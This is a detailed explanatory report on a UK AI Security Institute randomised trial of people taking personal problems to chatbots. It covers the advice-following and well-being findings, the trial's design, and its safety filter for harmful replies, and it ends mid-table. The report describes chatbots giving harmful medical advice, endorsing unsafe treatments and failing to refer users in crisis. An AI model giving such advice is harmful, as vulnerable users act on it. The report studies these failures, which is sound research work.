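# The UK AI Security Institute's trial of AI life advice and well-being

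## The September 2026 report and the study behind it

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, has run a large experiment on what happens when people take personal problems to a chatbot. Adults living in the UK spent 20 minutes chatting by text with a large language model, the kind of AI system that powers ChatGPT. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the others talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and measured their well-being again. Most of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

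山下 (2026) described the study for the Japanese technology news site ITmedia on 1 September 2026, in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*. The headline translates roughly as "People asked AI for life advice and about 80% did as they were told, but they got no happier, a UK institute's survey of 6,000 finds". The figures come from a real study, but the headline is misleading about what kind of study it was, how many people followed the advice, and who their happiness was compared with.

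### Three corrections to the headline

山下 (Yamashita) describes an experiment with separate groups, although "survey" suggests that somebody asked 6,000 people about their habits. The confusion comes partly from translation, since the Japanese word *chōsa* can mean either a survey or an investigation. The article also doesn't mention that people were assigned to the groups at random. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), published the same day on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that the study was a randomised controlled trial. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to different treatments, and one group, the control group, receives a treatment against which the others are compared. Here the control group was the hobby group, and the people who discussed a problem formed the advice group.

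Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask a chatbot about their marriage probably differ from people who don't. They may be lonelier, in more trouble, or fonder of chatbots. If a survey found them less happy than other people, nobody could tell whether the chatbot contributed. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the conversations.

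The 80% figure describes people who discussed a problem with a chatbot because a study asked them to. For the November 2025 version of the study, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and told them to stay on their topic. The trial cannot show whether people who consult a chatbot of their own accord follow its advice more or less often. They might follow it more often because they wanted an answer, or less often because they also ask friends and search online.

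The "about 80%" is generous. The researchers divided the advice group among eight conditions with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In the results published in August 2026, the share of people who reported following the advice ranged from 74.6% to 79.3% across the conditions, according to 山下. Only the top of that range is close to 80%, and "three-quarters or a little more" would have been a fairer summary. The headline also omits the hobby group, where 55.4% reported following something the chatbot had suggested, which makes the advice group's figure look much less startling.

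Participants in both groups said at the follow-up session whether they had followed the advice, and nobody observed what they had done. "By their own account" therefore applies to both groups. The phrase "did as they were told" presents their questionnaire answers as observed fact.

ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that well-being rose in both groups right after the conversation but had returned to its earlier level by the follow-up, with no lasting advantage for those who had discussed a problem. It reports the same result for all three language models in the trial. So the advice did not make people unhappy, though the headline could be read that way. The trial had no groups of people who kept their problem to themselves or took it to a friend, so the researchers did not compare the advice with either alternative.

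The comparison the journalists left out is also missing from the title of the research paper, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not …* by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025). The title ends with the lack of any gain in well-being and doesn't mention the hobby group. The comparison with a control group appears only in the abstract.

### Authors and versions

The paper is a preprint, which means the authors posted it publicly without waiting for a journal to review it. They can replace it with a new version at any time, and they did so here, changing most of the numbers.

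The first version of the study appeared in November 2025. It covered 2,302 people who talked in July 2025 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was then among the most widely used in the world. The fourth version, dated 26 August 2026, covers 6,474 people and adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Gemini 3 Pro from Google. The September press reports are based on this fourth version.

| | First version (November 2025) | August 2026 version |
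|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Advice group: reported following the advice | 75.6% overall | 74.6% to 79.3% across eight conditions |
| Hobby group: reported following the advice | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Well-being at follow-up, advice group against hobby group | no difference found | no difference found |

Both versions of the paper have the same title, so citing it by name doesn't identify which set of results is meant. The article by 山下 takes its numbers from the August 2026 version but credits a 2025 preprint. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* uses the first version and gives figures of 2,302 people and 75%. It describes all 2,302 as having asked the chatbot for advice, although about a ninth of them were in the hobby group. However, its wording that participants "claimed" to have followed the advice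 is more careful than the Japanese headline.

The figures in the two versions agree rather well. In both, about three-quarters of the advice group reported following the advice, and well-being at follow-up was the same. The hobby group's figure differed by about four percentage points. The later version included more people and two more models, so it gives better grounds for thinking that the main findings are not specific to GPT-4o.

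The first version lists ten authors. Nine give the AI Security Institute as their affiliation, including the corresponding authors, Lennart Luettgau and Christopher Summerfield. Max Rollwage and Keno Juechems give Limbic AI, a London company that makes AI for mental-health care. Juechems lists both organisations and did most of his work on the study while at Limbic. Limbic could benefit from a finding that general-purpose chatbots do little for well-being, and Luettgau and colleagues note that the plain chatbot in their study differs from systems designed for mental health. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the affiliation is no reason to distrust the group comparisons. It matters more when the result is used to argue for specialised products, which the trial did not test.

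Autograders, which are language models instructed to classify or score text, appear throughout the results. The researchers used them for tasks such as sorting conversations by topic and judging how serious a participant's problem was. They also trained one to catch harmful advice before it reached a participant. Autograders can misjudge a text, as human readers can, so their scores contain some error.

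The other term, the 95% interval, is the range in which the effect lies with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model. A range is needed because any difference between two groups is an estimate, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. In the first version, the advice group followed advice at a rate 16 percentage points higher than the hobby group, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. The whole interval lies above zero, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. The first version's interval for the difference in well-being at follow-up ran from slightly below zero to slightly above it. That is consistent with no difference or with a small difference in either direction, so "no difference found" is a safer phrase than "no difference".

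### How many people ask chatbots for personal advice

Several British polls suggest that a substantial minority of people take personal problems to chatbots, which gives the trial practical importance. However, the polls asked different groups different questions.

The most informative is a survey by Florence Enock and Helen Margetts, published in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). The institute, a department of the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 adults online in December 2025, choosing them to match the make-up of the UK population. Among those who regularly used language models, 31% reported using them for personal and emotional support, which included talking through problems and asking for help with decisions. Of all respondents, 38% said they trusted the models for advice on personal relationships, and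 67% trusted them for information about health. The AI Security Institute paid for part of this research, though the Oxford Internet Institute states that the funders had no role in its design or analysis. Because the survey was carried out only once, it can show that many people use AI in this way but gives little evidence that they "increasingly" do, as the title claims.

A later poll has a lower figure because it counts all adults instead of regular users. The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released the poll on 22 October 2026, and the polling company Opinium interviewed 2,000 British adults for it. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, compared with 42% among Generation Z, the youngest adults in the poll.

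That 21% is close to the result of an Ipsos poll from July 2025, when the trial's first participants were talking to GPT-4o. *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) reports that nearly two in ten of the 2,189 people polled, aged 16 to 75 in Great Britain, turned to AI for "advice about personal problems or issues". The similarity doesn't show that the habit stopped growing in between, because the polls came from different companies and covered different age ranges, and a change of wording can easily move an answer by several points. A reasonable reading of both is that about a fifth of British adults turn to AI for this kind of advice.

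The worldwide figures are rougher. In the first version of the paper, Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data which suggest that up to 20% of language model users regularly ask for personal advice, and they put the number of GPT-4o users at about 800 million. Together, these figures give up to 160 million people. That estimate dates from 2025 and is an upper bound, because the 20% is also an upper bound, but even a quarter of it would be 40 million people taking advice from a handful of systems.

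In the Social Market Foundation's poll, 54% of those who used AI for personal advice found it more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. This is weaker evidence in the chatbots' favour than it seems. People who tried a chatbot once and found it useless have mostly stopped, so they are not among those answering the question. "Helpful" might also mean that the chatbot replied at two in the morning or took the user's side. A person can value a conversation for such reasons and still be no better off a few weeks later.

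Usage figures and satisfaction ratings cannot show whether people are better off, and there was little experimental evidence when the trial began. Luettgau and colleagues describe earlier studies that checked the accuracy of language models' medical and legal advice, and others that tested purpose-built mental-health products, whose long-term effects are still unsettled. Experiments on ordinary conversation with an AI had often found a brief improvement in mood, but did not establish whether it came from discussing a problem or just from a pleasant exchange with an attentive partner. The trial included the hobby group to separate these two explanations. If any friendly conversation with a chatbot makes people feel better, a group that talks about gardening or football should feel better too, so only a larger improvement among people who discussed a problem would be evidence that discussing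 it helps.

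## How the trial was run

Luettgau and colleagues ran the trial online in two sessions, two to three weeks apart. Anna, a hypothetical participant, is a 41-year-old office worker in Leeds who takes part in paid studies. She talks to GPT-4o, the only chatbot in the first version of the trial.

### One participant, two sessions

Anna gives written consent. The researchers tell her that the advice will come from a language model and that she should treat it with caution. She fills in questionnaires on her mood, health and well-being, and gives her age, education and other personal details. She then chooses between health, careers and relationships, picks careers, and answers 16 questions about her working life.

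Participants answer blunt questions about the topic they pick. Those who pick careers say whether their colleagues treat them badly, whether their job bores them, whether they are overdue for promotion and whether they have debts that worry them. Those who pick relationships say whether they often feel lonely, whether others have betrayed them and whether people find them physically unattractive. The health questions cover pain, sleep, weight, smoking and drinking. Each list ends with an open question about anything else that bothers the participant.

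The researchers wrote these lists to steer each person's conversation towards one topic. Nearly every question is about a possible problem, so a participant who arrived with nothing on their mind could still find one to discuss. In ordinary life, people usually open a chatbot because something is already bothering them. Some of the advice group probably discussed problems they would not otherwise have raised with anyone that week.

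Anna is then randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, with an equal chance of each. Eight of them make up the advice group, and the ninth is the hobby group. Because assignment comes after the questions, people in the hobby group had apparently also gone through their own problems before they talked about gardening or football. This helps the comparison because both groups began the conversation with the same preparation, but it also means that the hobby group did a little more than chat about hobbies.

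Anna is assigned to the advice group and spends 20 minutes chatting with the chatbot about the promotion she keeps missing. A safety filter checks each reply before she sees it. Afterwards she repeats the well-being questionnaires, rates the conversation and says whether she intends to follow the advice. At the follow-up she completes the questionnaires a third time and reports whether she followed the advice and whether it made her feel better. Both sessions end with information about where to find mental-health support.

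### The nine conditions

The eight advice conditions are the combinations of three choices about the system prompt, each with two options. The advantage of this factorial design is that every person in the advice group counts towards all three comparisons. To estimate the effect of personal information, for example, the researchers could compare the half of the advice group whose chatbot had it with the half whose chatbot didn't, because the other two factors balance out.

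| Factor | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Minimal: act as a helpful assistant with expertise in therapy and medicine, and keep the user safe | Safety-oriented: follow fifteen instructions, such as relying on evidence, checking for contraindications and referring the user to an expert |
| Type of advice | General: behave like a good friend and give any kind of advice | Actionable: behave like a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician and give specific steps |
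| Personal information | None beyond the topic and the participant's answer to one question | The same, plus demographics, questionnaire answers and a description of the problem |

The actionable prompt gave avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed as an example of good advice, since a person can do it tonight and again tomorrow. "Try to work less" didn't count as good advice because it doesn't say how.

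The factor names don't fully describe the prompts. The "minimal" safety prompt still included an instruction to keep the user safe. It also described the model as an expert in therapy and medicine, which the safety-oriented prompt did not. The actionable prompt asked for concrete steps, but it also changed the chatbot's role from friend to professional. If actionable advice had worked better, nobody could have told whether the concrete steps or the professional manner was the cause.

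In the "no personal information" condition, the chatbot still received Anna's topic and her answer to one of the questions, and she could tell it anything she liked during the 20 minutes. The trial therefore compared a chatbot given some information about the person at the start with one given more.

The hobby group's prompt was much shorter. It supplied a topic, a question and the participant's answer, and told the model to engage with the user on that topic for 20 minutes. Even the barest advice prompt gave the model a claim to expertise, the manner of a good friend and the goal of helping the user work through an issue. The hobby prompt had none of these, so Luettgau and colleagues understate the difference when they describe it as set to the baseline on all three factors. The two groups differed in what the chatbot was told to do as well as in what people talked about. The hobby prompt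 also didn't discourage the model from giving advice.

### Who took part

Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,309 people through Prolific between 3 and 10 July 2025, in batches of 80 to 500. Participants had to live in the UK, speak fluent English and be at least 18. They earned at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the follow-up, which ran from 17 to 31 July. The higher rate was meant to encourage people to return.

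It seems to have worked, as about 95% returned for the follow-up. Another 17 people had dropped out during the conversation. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between conditions. This matters more than the total, because if the advice had upset people and they had skipped the follow-up, the advice group would have looked better than it was. Too few people were missing to account for the gap in advice-following. Even if everyone missing from the advice group had ignored the advice and everyone missing from the hobby group had followed it, the gap would only shrink from 16 percentage points to about 10.

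The researchers excluded seven participants for apparently using another language model to write their side of the conversation. An autograder flagged anyone with more than two messages that looked machine-written, and a person then checked the result. That left 2,302 people, of whom 2,190 completed both sessions.

The sample's demographics broadly matched UK census data, and Luettgau and colleagues call it representative. But everyone in it had signed up to Prolific, so they were presumably more comfortable than average with typing about their problems on a screen, a difference that matching demographics cannot correct for.

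The researchers used the version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, which was 14 months old by the time of the trial, and ran it in their own experimental software. People who used ChatGPT in July 2025 may have been talking to a different version, and theirs did not have the trial's system prompts and safety filter.

### Sample size and advance planning

Luettgau and colleagues based their sample size on those of similar studies. They did not carry out a formal power analysis, which estimates how many people a study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They also do not mention preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

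Other researchers in this field have done both. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers preregistered the trial and decided in advance that the smallest effect they cared about was 0.30 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). They used simulations to set a target of 380 people per condition, which would give them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Because they reported this target, readers can see that the final sample of 992 people across three conditions fell short of the planned 1,140.

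The UK trial's missing power analysis matters less now that the results are in, because the 95% intervals show how precise each estimate is. But readers have no statement, made beforehand, of how large a gain in well-being would have been worth finding. So when a result is "no difference found", they must decide for themselves whether the interval excludes every gain they would care about.

The trial was not preregistered, which is a bigger problem for some results than for others. Comparing the advice group with the hobby group is such an obvious analysis that the researchers had little room to choose a flattering one. They had much more freedom when they looked for the characteristics of people who follow advice, because they fitted 29 statistical models with different combinations of predictors and reported the one that fitted best. That is a legitimate way to explore data, but patterns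 found this way need to be confirmed in a new sample.

The trial was better suited to comparing prompts than to comparing advice with hobby conversations, which was the comparison that made the news. Participants had an equal chance of being assigned to each of nine conditions, which put 2,046 people in the advice group and only 256 in the hobby group. With so few people in the hobby group, the difference between the groups can't be estimated as precisely. The interval for the effect of the advice conversation on advice-following was 12 percentage points wide, while the one for the effect of personal information, which compares two halves of the advice group, was about 8. Splitting participants evenly between the advice and hobby groups would have narrowed the first interval by more than a third.

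### The two added models

According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, the researchers added Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro for the August 2026 version, kept the three prompt factors and the hobby group, and had each participant talk to only one model. Neither that account nor the one by 山下 gives the dates of the new conversations or explains how participants ended up with a particular model.

The trial probably ran in successive waves. Google did not release Gemini 3 Pro until November 2025, so the researchers could not have assigned anyone to it in July. If the new total of 6,474 includes the original 2,302 people, 4,172 joined later. That is an average of 2,086 for each new model, close to the size of the first sample, as one would expect if the researchers had repeated the trial once per model. They may instead have randomly divided the later participants between Llama and Gemini, but that random assignment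 could not have included the July participants.

Some studies have randomised people between models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice. If one model's users did better, the only plausible explanations were the model and chance.

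Testing the models in separate waves introduced other differences between their users. People who talked to GPT-4o in July 2025 and people who talked to Gemini many months later did so in different seasons, had been reading different news and probably differed in how used they were to chatbots. Any of these differences could affect their mood or their willingness to take advice, so a ranking of the three models would be unreliable. The comparison between discussing problems and discussing hobbies is more reliable, because random assignment protects it within each model as long as each wave had its own hobby group. In that case, the added waves also repeat the original trial.

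### Whether the conversations went as planned

Random assignment is of little use if participants ignore it, for example if someone in the hobby group spends the 20 minutes talking about a divorce. To check, Luettgau and colleagues used GPT-4o as an autograder, and it classed 98.5% of conversations as being on the assigned kind of topic. GPT-4o was judging its own conversations, but it is easy to tell a chat about knitting from one about insomnia, and a few errors would hardly change the result.

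For the second check, another autograder labelled every chatbot message as either advice or something else, such as a question, an explanation or an expression of sympathy. A conversation's advice density is the share of its chatbot messages labelled as advice. A message with six suggestions counts the same as a message with one.

In the hobby group, the chatbot gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, or around four suggestions in a conversation with ten replies, although nobody had asked it to make any. The autograder's definition of advice was broad enough to include a list of board games the user might enjoy. This is why it made sense to ask the hobby group at the follow-up whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, and why participants so often said yes.

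The share of chatbot messages containing advice was 0.4 in the hobby group and 0.52 higher in the advice group (95% interval 0.48 to 0.55). This implies that roughly nine in ten messages from the advice group's chatbot contained advice. Its replies were also about 100 words longer on average. The two groups had clearly different conversations, as the researchers intended, but the hobby group still received some advice, and the trial had no group whose chatbot only listened.

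The prompt factors changed advice density much less. Actionable prompts raised it by 0.02 and safety-oriented prompts lowered it by 0.04, while personal information made no detectable difference. Nearly every message already contained advice, so there was little room for an increase. Actionable prompts also added about 42 words to the average reply. They seem to have changed how detailed the chatbot's suggestions were more than how often it made them, which is a modest contrast for testing whether concrete advice works better.

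### Which comparisons random assignment supports

In the first version, the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either a problem or a hobby. For those discussing a problem, they also randomly assigned which of the eight prompts the chatbot received. Comparisons between those groups can therefore show cause and effect for advice-following, well-being and anything else measured afterwards.

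Everything else came from the participants or from the conversation. Anna chose to talk about careers, so if people follow career advice less often than health advice, the cause may be the advice or the kind of person who picks careers. Nobody assigned the severity of her problem or the stakes of the advice she received, and doing so ethically would have been hard. She also partly determined how much advice she got. People followed advice more often after conversations with a higher advice density, but this may be because people who are keen to act ask for more suggestions and then act on more of them. Luettgau and colleagues warn against a causal reading for much the same reason.

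Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't does not reliably show whether the advice helped. Suppose that Anna asks her manager for a meeting, as the chatbot suggested, and feels better two weeks later, while another participant with the same problem does nothing and feels the same as before. The advice may have helped Anna, or she may have been more energetic from the start and would have asked for the meeting and felt better without the chatbot. Random assignment cannot separate these explanations, because it took place before either participant decided what to do.

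Comparing only the people in each group who said they followed the advice doesn't solve the problem. A larger share of the advice group than of the hobby group reported following it, so the hobby group's followers may include a larger share of people who act on almost any suggestion. The two full groups were alike on average when the conversations began, but the followers in each may not have been.

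## How harmful advice was filtered out and how much there was

Luettgau and colleagues used a language model much smaller than GPT-4o as a safety filter. If the filter classed one of GPT-4o's replies as potentially harmful, the software discarded the reply and GPT-4o wrote another. The researchers also used what the filter caught to estimate how much harmful advice GPT-4o would have given without it. Both the participants' protection and the published harm rates therefore depend on how well the filter worked.

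### Building the filter

The researchers first needed examples of good and bad advice. Nine professional advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, helped them choose topics people were likely to ask about, from pay negotiations and quarrels with in-laws to self-harm and stopping prescribed medication. Experts also wrote a rubric for each field to grade advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), based on how far the advice departed from best practice and how much psychological or physical harm it could do.

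GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then generated 6,707 examples, each an invented question with a reply meant to have a particular level of harm. Two professionals graded each example independently, and a third stepped in if their grades were more than one level apart. The researchers removed the most disputed examples, leaving 6,274.

They used these to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which means they trained it further on this one task. A version that predicted all five levels was right 70% of the time, and most of its errors were close to the correct level. But a filter only has to decide whether to block a reply, so the researchers trained another version to separate levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4. It was right 96% of the time on examples held back from training, compared with 77% before fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored 93% with instructions alone. A much larger Llama model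 scored 97% but would have cost more to run.

Pareto, the company that worked with the institute on the expert grading, links to public copies of the filter and the dataset, so other researchers can try the filter on their own cases.

### How far the experts agreed

Two people who grade advice at random will sometimes give the same grade. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

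kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the graders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. If graders use all five levels equally often, they will agree by chance 20% of the time. On that assumption, the kappas in the trial correspond to these rates of agreement.

| Field | Kappa | Same grade given, if all levels are used equally | Share of training examples |
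|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | .35 | 48% | 15.3% |
| Careers | .25 | 40% | 32.3% |
| Relationships | .23 | 38% | 37.7% |
| Mental health | .11 | 29% | 14.7% |

By the usual labels, agreement was "slight" for mental health and "fair" for the rest. Mental health also had the fewest training examples, although bad advice can be especially dangerous in that field.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from these numbers. The ordinary form of kappa counts grades of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as grades of 0 and 4, yet two experts who gave a 3 and a 4 would both want the reply blocked. Only 423 examples, or about 6%, had grades far enough apart for the researchers to drop them, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels.

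They also ignored the grades of anyone whose own kappa was below .21. The average kappa for mental health was well below that, so many of its graders were presumably excluded, and some examples were left with only one expert's grade. This made the data more consistent but doesn't guarantee that the remaining graders were right, because an expert can disagree with colleagues and still be correct.

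### What the 96% leaves out

The researchers left out level 2, the middle of the scale, when they trained and tested the final filter. They tested it on 440 examples, after removing the cases the experts disagreed on most. The filter's 96% accuracy therefore means it made about 18 mistakes on fairly clear-cut advice.

Nobody knows how well the filter handles borderline advice. Luettgau and colleagues write that it flagged everything above level 1, which would include level 2, but they did not train it on any level 2 examples or report how it classified them. Suppose GPT-4o suggests that Anna threaten to resign unless she gets her promotion. That might be sound advice if she has savings and another job offer, but terrible advice if she is in debt. Experts could easily disagree about it, and the filter might or might not block it. I expect such advice to be more common in everyday conversations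 than plainly dangerous advice.

The test examples were also artificial. Each was an invented question with a single reply, often deliberately made harmful using GPT-4. In the trial, replies came in the middle of real conversations, from a model meant to be helpful. The 96% accuracy may not hold for those conversations, and Luettgau and colleagues report no separate figure for them.

### How often the chatbots gave harmful advice

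After the first version of the trial, the researchers read the replies that the filter had flagged. They judged that 0.09% of all of GPT-4o's replies potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one such reply. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include about 9,600 with a potentially harmful reply.

The manual review was necessary because harmful replies were rare. If the filter had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, false alarms would have outnumbered correct flags by about eleven to one. But the researchers describe reviewing only flagged replies, so the 0.09% figure leaves out any harmful advice the filter missed.

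According to a summary on the personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 0.33% of replies in the August 2026 version were potentially harmful, and 73 people (1.13%) would have seen at least one. These figures deserve less weight than those Luettgau and colleagues published themselves in the first version. The share of potentially harmful replies is nearly four times as high as in the first version, but the share of people who would have seen one has hardly changed. If conversations were about as long as before, each affected person would have seen roughly three such replies instead of one.

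The apparent increase from 0.09% to 0.33% may simply reflect false alarms. The website describes the 0.33% as replies judged potentially harmful before removal and doesn't mention a manual review, so the two figures may not be comparable. Either way, these numbers don't show that Llama or Gemini gives more dangerous advice than GPT-4o.

In the first version, the safety-oriented prompt did not measurably reduce harmful advice. The estimate was a slight increase, with a 95% interval that included zero. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited impact on safety, which is too strong for a result based on so few cases. If the safety-oriented prompt had halved the number of people affected, about 15 of the 22 would have had the minimal prompt and seven the safety-oriented one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. The minimal prompt also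 told the model to keep the user safe, so the trial did not test what happens without any safety instruction.

The researchers give conflicting accounts of which statistical model of harm rates fitted best. In their results, they report that it was the model with a single rate for all conditions, but in their methods they give the better score to the model with separate rates. The discrepancy matters little because none of the comparisons between conditions showed a clear difference.

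### Why ordinary chatbots could do worse

The harm rates are estimates for an unfiltered chatbot, but participants used one with a filter that replaced the most obviously harmful replies before anyone saw them. With the filter in place, no participant reported seeing harmful or distressing content, and individual mental health worsened about equally often in every condition. The filter could also have made the harm rates too low. After it replaced a bad reply, the conversation continued from a better one, whereas in an ordinary chat the user might have taken up the bad suggestion and received more bad advice.

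The participants were members of the general public, and the researchers did not recruit people with a clinical diagnosis. Each had only one conversation, usually about a fairly low-stakes problem. Luettgau and colleagues warn against applying the results to vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot over long periods.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines 128 real, high-risk conversations between ChatGPT and users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In 61 of them, the main problem was incorrect or harmful advice, which included missing safety warnings and advice that was unsafe because the patient was an infant. In another quarter, ChatGPT endorsed a harmful treatment, for example by suggesting doses of prescription-grade drugs without safeguards. All 128 conversations had already been identified as high-risk, so these shares can't be compared with the trial's 0.09%.

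The trial did not test whether the chatbot's technical advice was accurate, but Bean and colleagues did in another trial, led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The participants then played the patient, with help from a language model or, in the control group, from their usual sources.

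Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

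Participants missed out on some of the models' knowledge because they left out information when asking and didn't always use the answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants listed.

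A filter that checks one reply at a time would struggle to catch such failures. In the Oxford-led trial, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. That advice is sensible for a migraine, so a filter would need considerable medical knowledge to recognise the danger. No filter could have recognised the danger if the user had left out the crucial symptom.

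The participants were acting out invented illnesses, and people with a real headache might describe it more carefully or press harder for an answer. The models are also old now, but GPT-4o was one of them, so the result is directly relevant to the chatbot in the first version of the UK trial.

### Users in crisis

A chatbot can also fail someone by leaving out help they urgently need. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer users to resources. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same research, a Scale AI study called DistressBench. In 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a user's distress but did not point them to help such as a suicide hotline.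 Voss's headline wrongly applies this figure to chatbots instead of conversations. The problem was worst in conversations with several exchanges, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral.

An earlier study with simulated teenagers had similar results. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that general-purpose chatbots failed to suggest appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a particular character, did worse.

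Other tests are more encouraging, at least about suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the company Mpathic's tests of six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Mello-Klein's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* also reports progress in responding to suicidal thoughts but continuing weakness on most other conditions.

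These failure rates are hundreds of times higher than the UK trial's 0.09%, mainly because they cover whole conversations with people in serious trouble and count a missing referral as a failure. The trial's figure covers single replies, mostly about everyday problems, and its filter might well have passed a sympathetic reply without a helpline number. Simulated users are a weakness of this kind of research because they could make chatbots look safer than they are. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the models scored better than they had with real people, and the two sets of results matched only weakly.

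### Who should provide the protection

Luettgau and colleagues argue that protection should come from developers and not depend on users' discretion. Their main reason is that participants seemed about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. The researchers had also told all participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, but there was no unwarned group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the warning made a difference.

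I think the conclusion is right, but this is weak evidence for it. The filter had removed the advice most likely to be harmful, so following the rest may often have been reasonable, even when the stakes were high. The trial cannot show whether people would have followed the bad advice that the filter blocked for 22 participants. The Oxford-led trial is better evidence, because its participants saw both correct and incorrect suggestions and were poor at telling them apart. Telling such people to be careful would probably not help much.

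The UK trial shows that an extra filter is practical. A small model can check every reply before a user sees it, and a false alarm only means waiting for another reply. But a developer who copied this filter would still have to deal with borderline advice, missing referrals and users who leave out important facts. Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with real users before releasing them for healthcare. It would be sensible to test the filters the same way.

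## How many people followed the advice, and on which problems

With the filter in place, 75% to 79% of people who discussed a problem with the chatbot reported following its advice, depending on the condition, compared with 55% of those who discussed a hobby, according to 山下's figures for the August 2026 version.

| | August 2026, lowest advice condition | August 2026, highest advice condition | First version, all advice conditions |
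|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice, advice group | 74.6% | 79.3% | 75.6% |
| Followed advice, hobby group | 55.4% | 55.4% | 59.5% |
| Difference in percentage points | 19.2 | 23.9 | 16.1 |
| Ratio | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.27 |

The difference in percentage points is the easiest of these to interpret. It is the number of extra people per 100 who reported following advice because they had discussed a problem rather than a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues describe the first version's gap as a 27% increase, which is correct as a ratio, but a hurried reader could mistake it for 27 percentage points when the difference was 16.

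The gap grew from the first version to the second mainly because the hobby group's figure fell from 59.5% to 55.4%. Only about 240 people in that group completed the first version's follow-up, so chance alone could have moved their figure by six points in either direction, which is enough to explain the fall.

Chance could also account for most of the spread among the advice conditions. If the researchers again divided people evenly, each condition in the August 2026 version had about 700 participants. The highest and lowest of eight groups that size would typically differ by four or five percentage points even if every prompt worked equally well, so the condition that reached 79.3% may have done so by chance.

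### What counts as following

Luettgau and colleagues recorded whether people followed the advice as a yes or no, but they do not give the wording of the question behind these figures. They give only a related question from the follow-up, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The wording matters because a chatbot can make a dozen suggestions in 20 minutes, and someone who tried one of them might answer yes to "Did you follow any of the advice?" and no to "Did you follow the advice?"

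A yes-or-no answer also favours the group that received more suggestions. In a conversation with ten replies, about four contained advice in the hobby group and about nine in the advice group. If each of those replies independently had a 20% chance of leading to action, 59% of people with four would act on at least one, as would 87% of people with nine. The real figure for the advice group was 75.6%, so on this crude assumption its members were less likely to act on any single reply than people in the hobby group.

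The assumption is unrealistic, because chatbots repeat themselves and people who act on one suggestion are more likely to act on another. But it shows that the gap between the groups could come from the amount of advice, even if people find a chatbot no more convincing about their marriage than about their garden.

### Health, relationships and careers

To compare topics, the researchers had a language model summarise each participant's problem in up to ten words and sort the summaries into ten categories. They checked 200 of its choices by hand and agreed with 97.5%. They then compared how often people who had discussed health, relationships or careers followed the advice. The figures for the August 2026 version come from ぱふぅ家のホームページ.

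| Topic | First version | August 2026 version |
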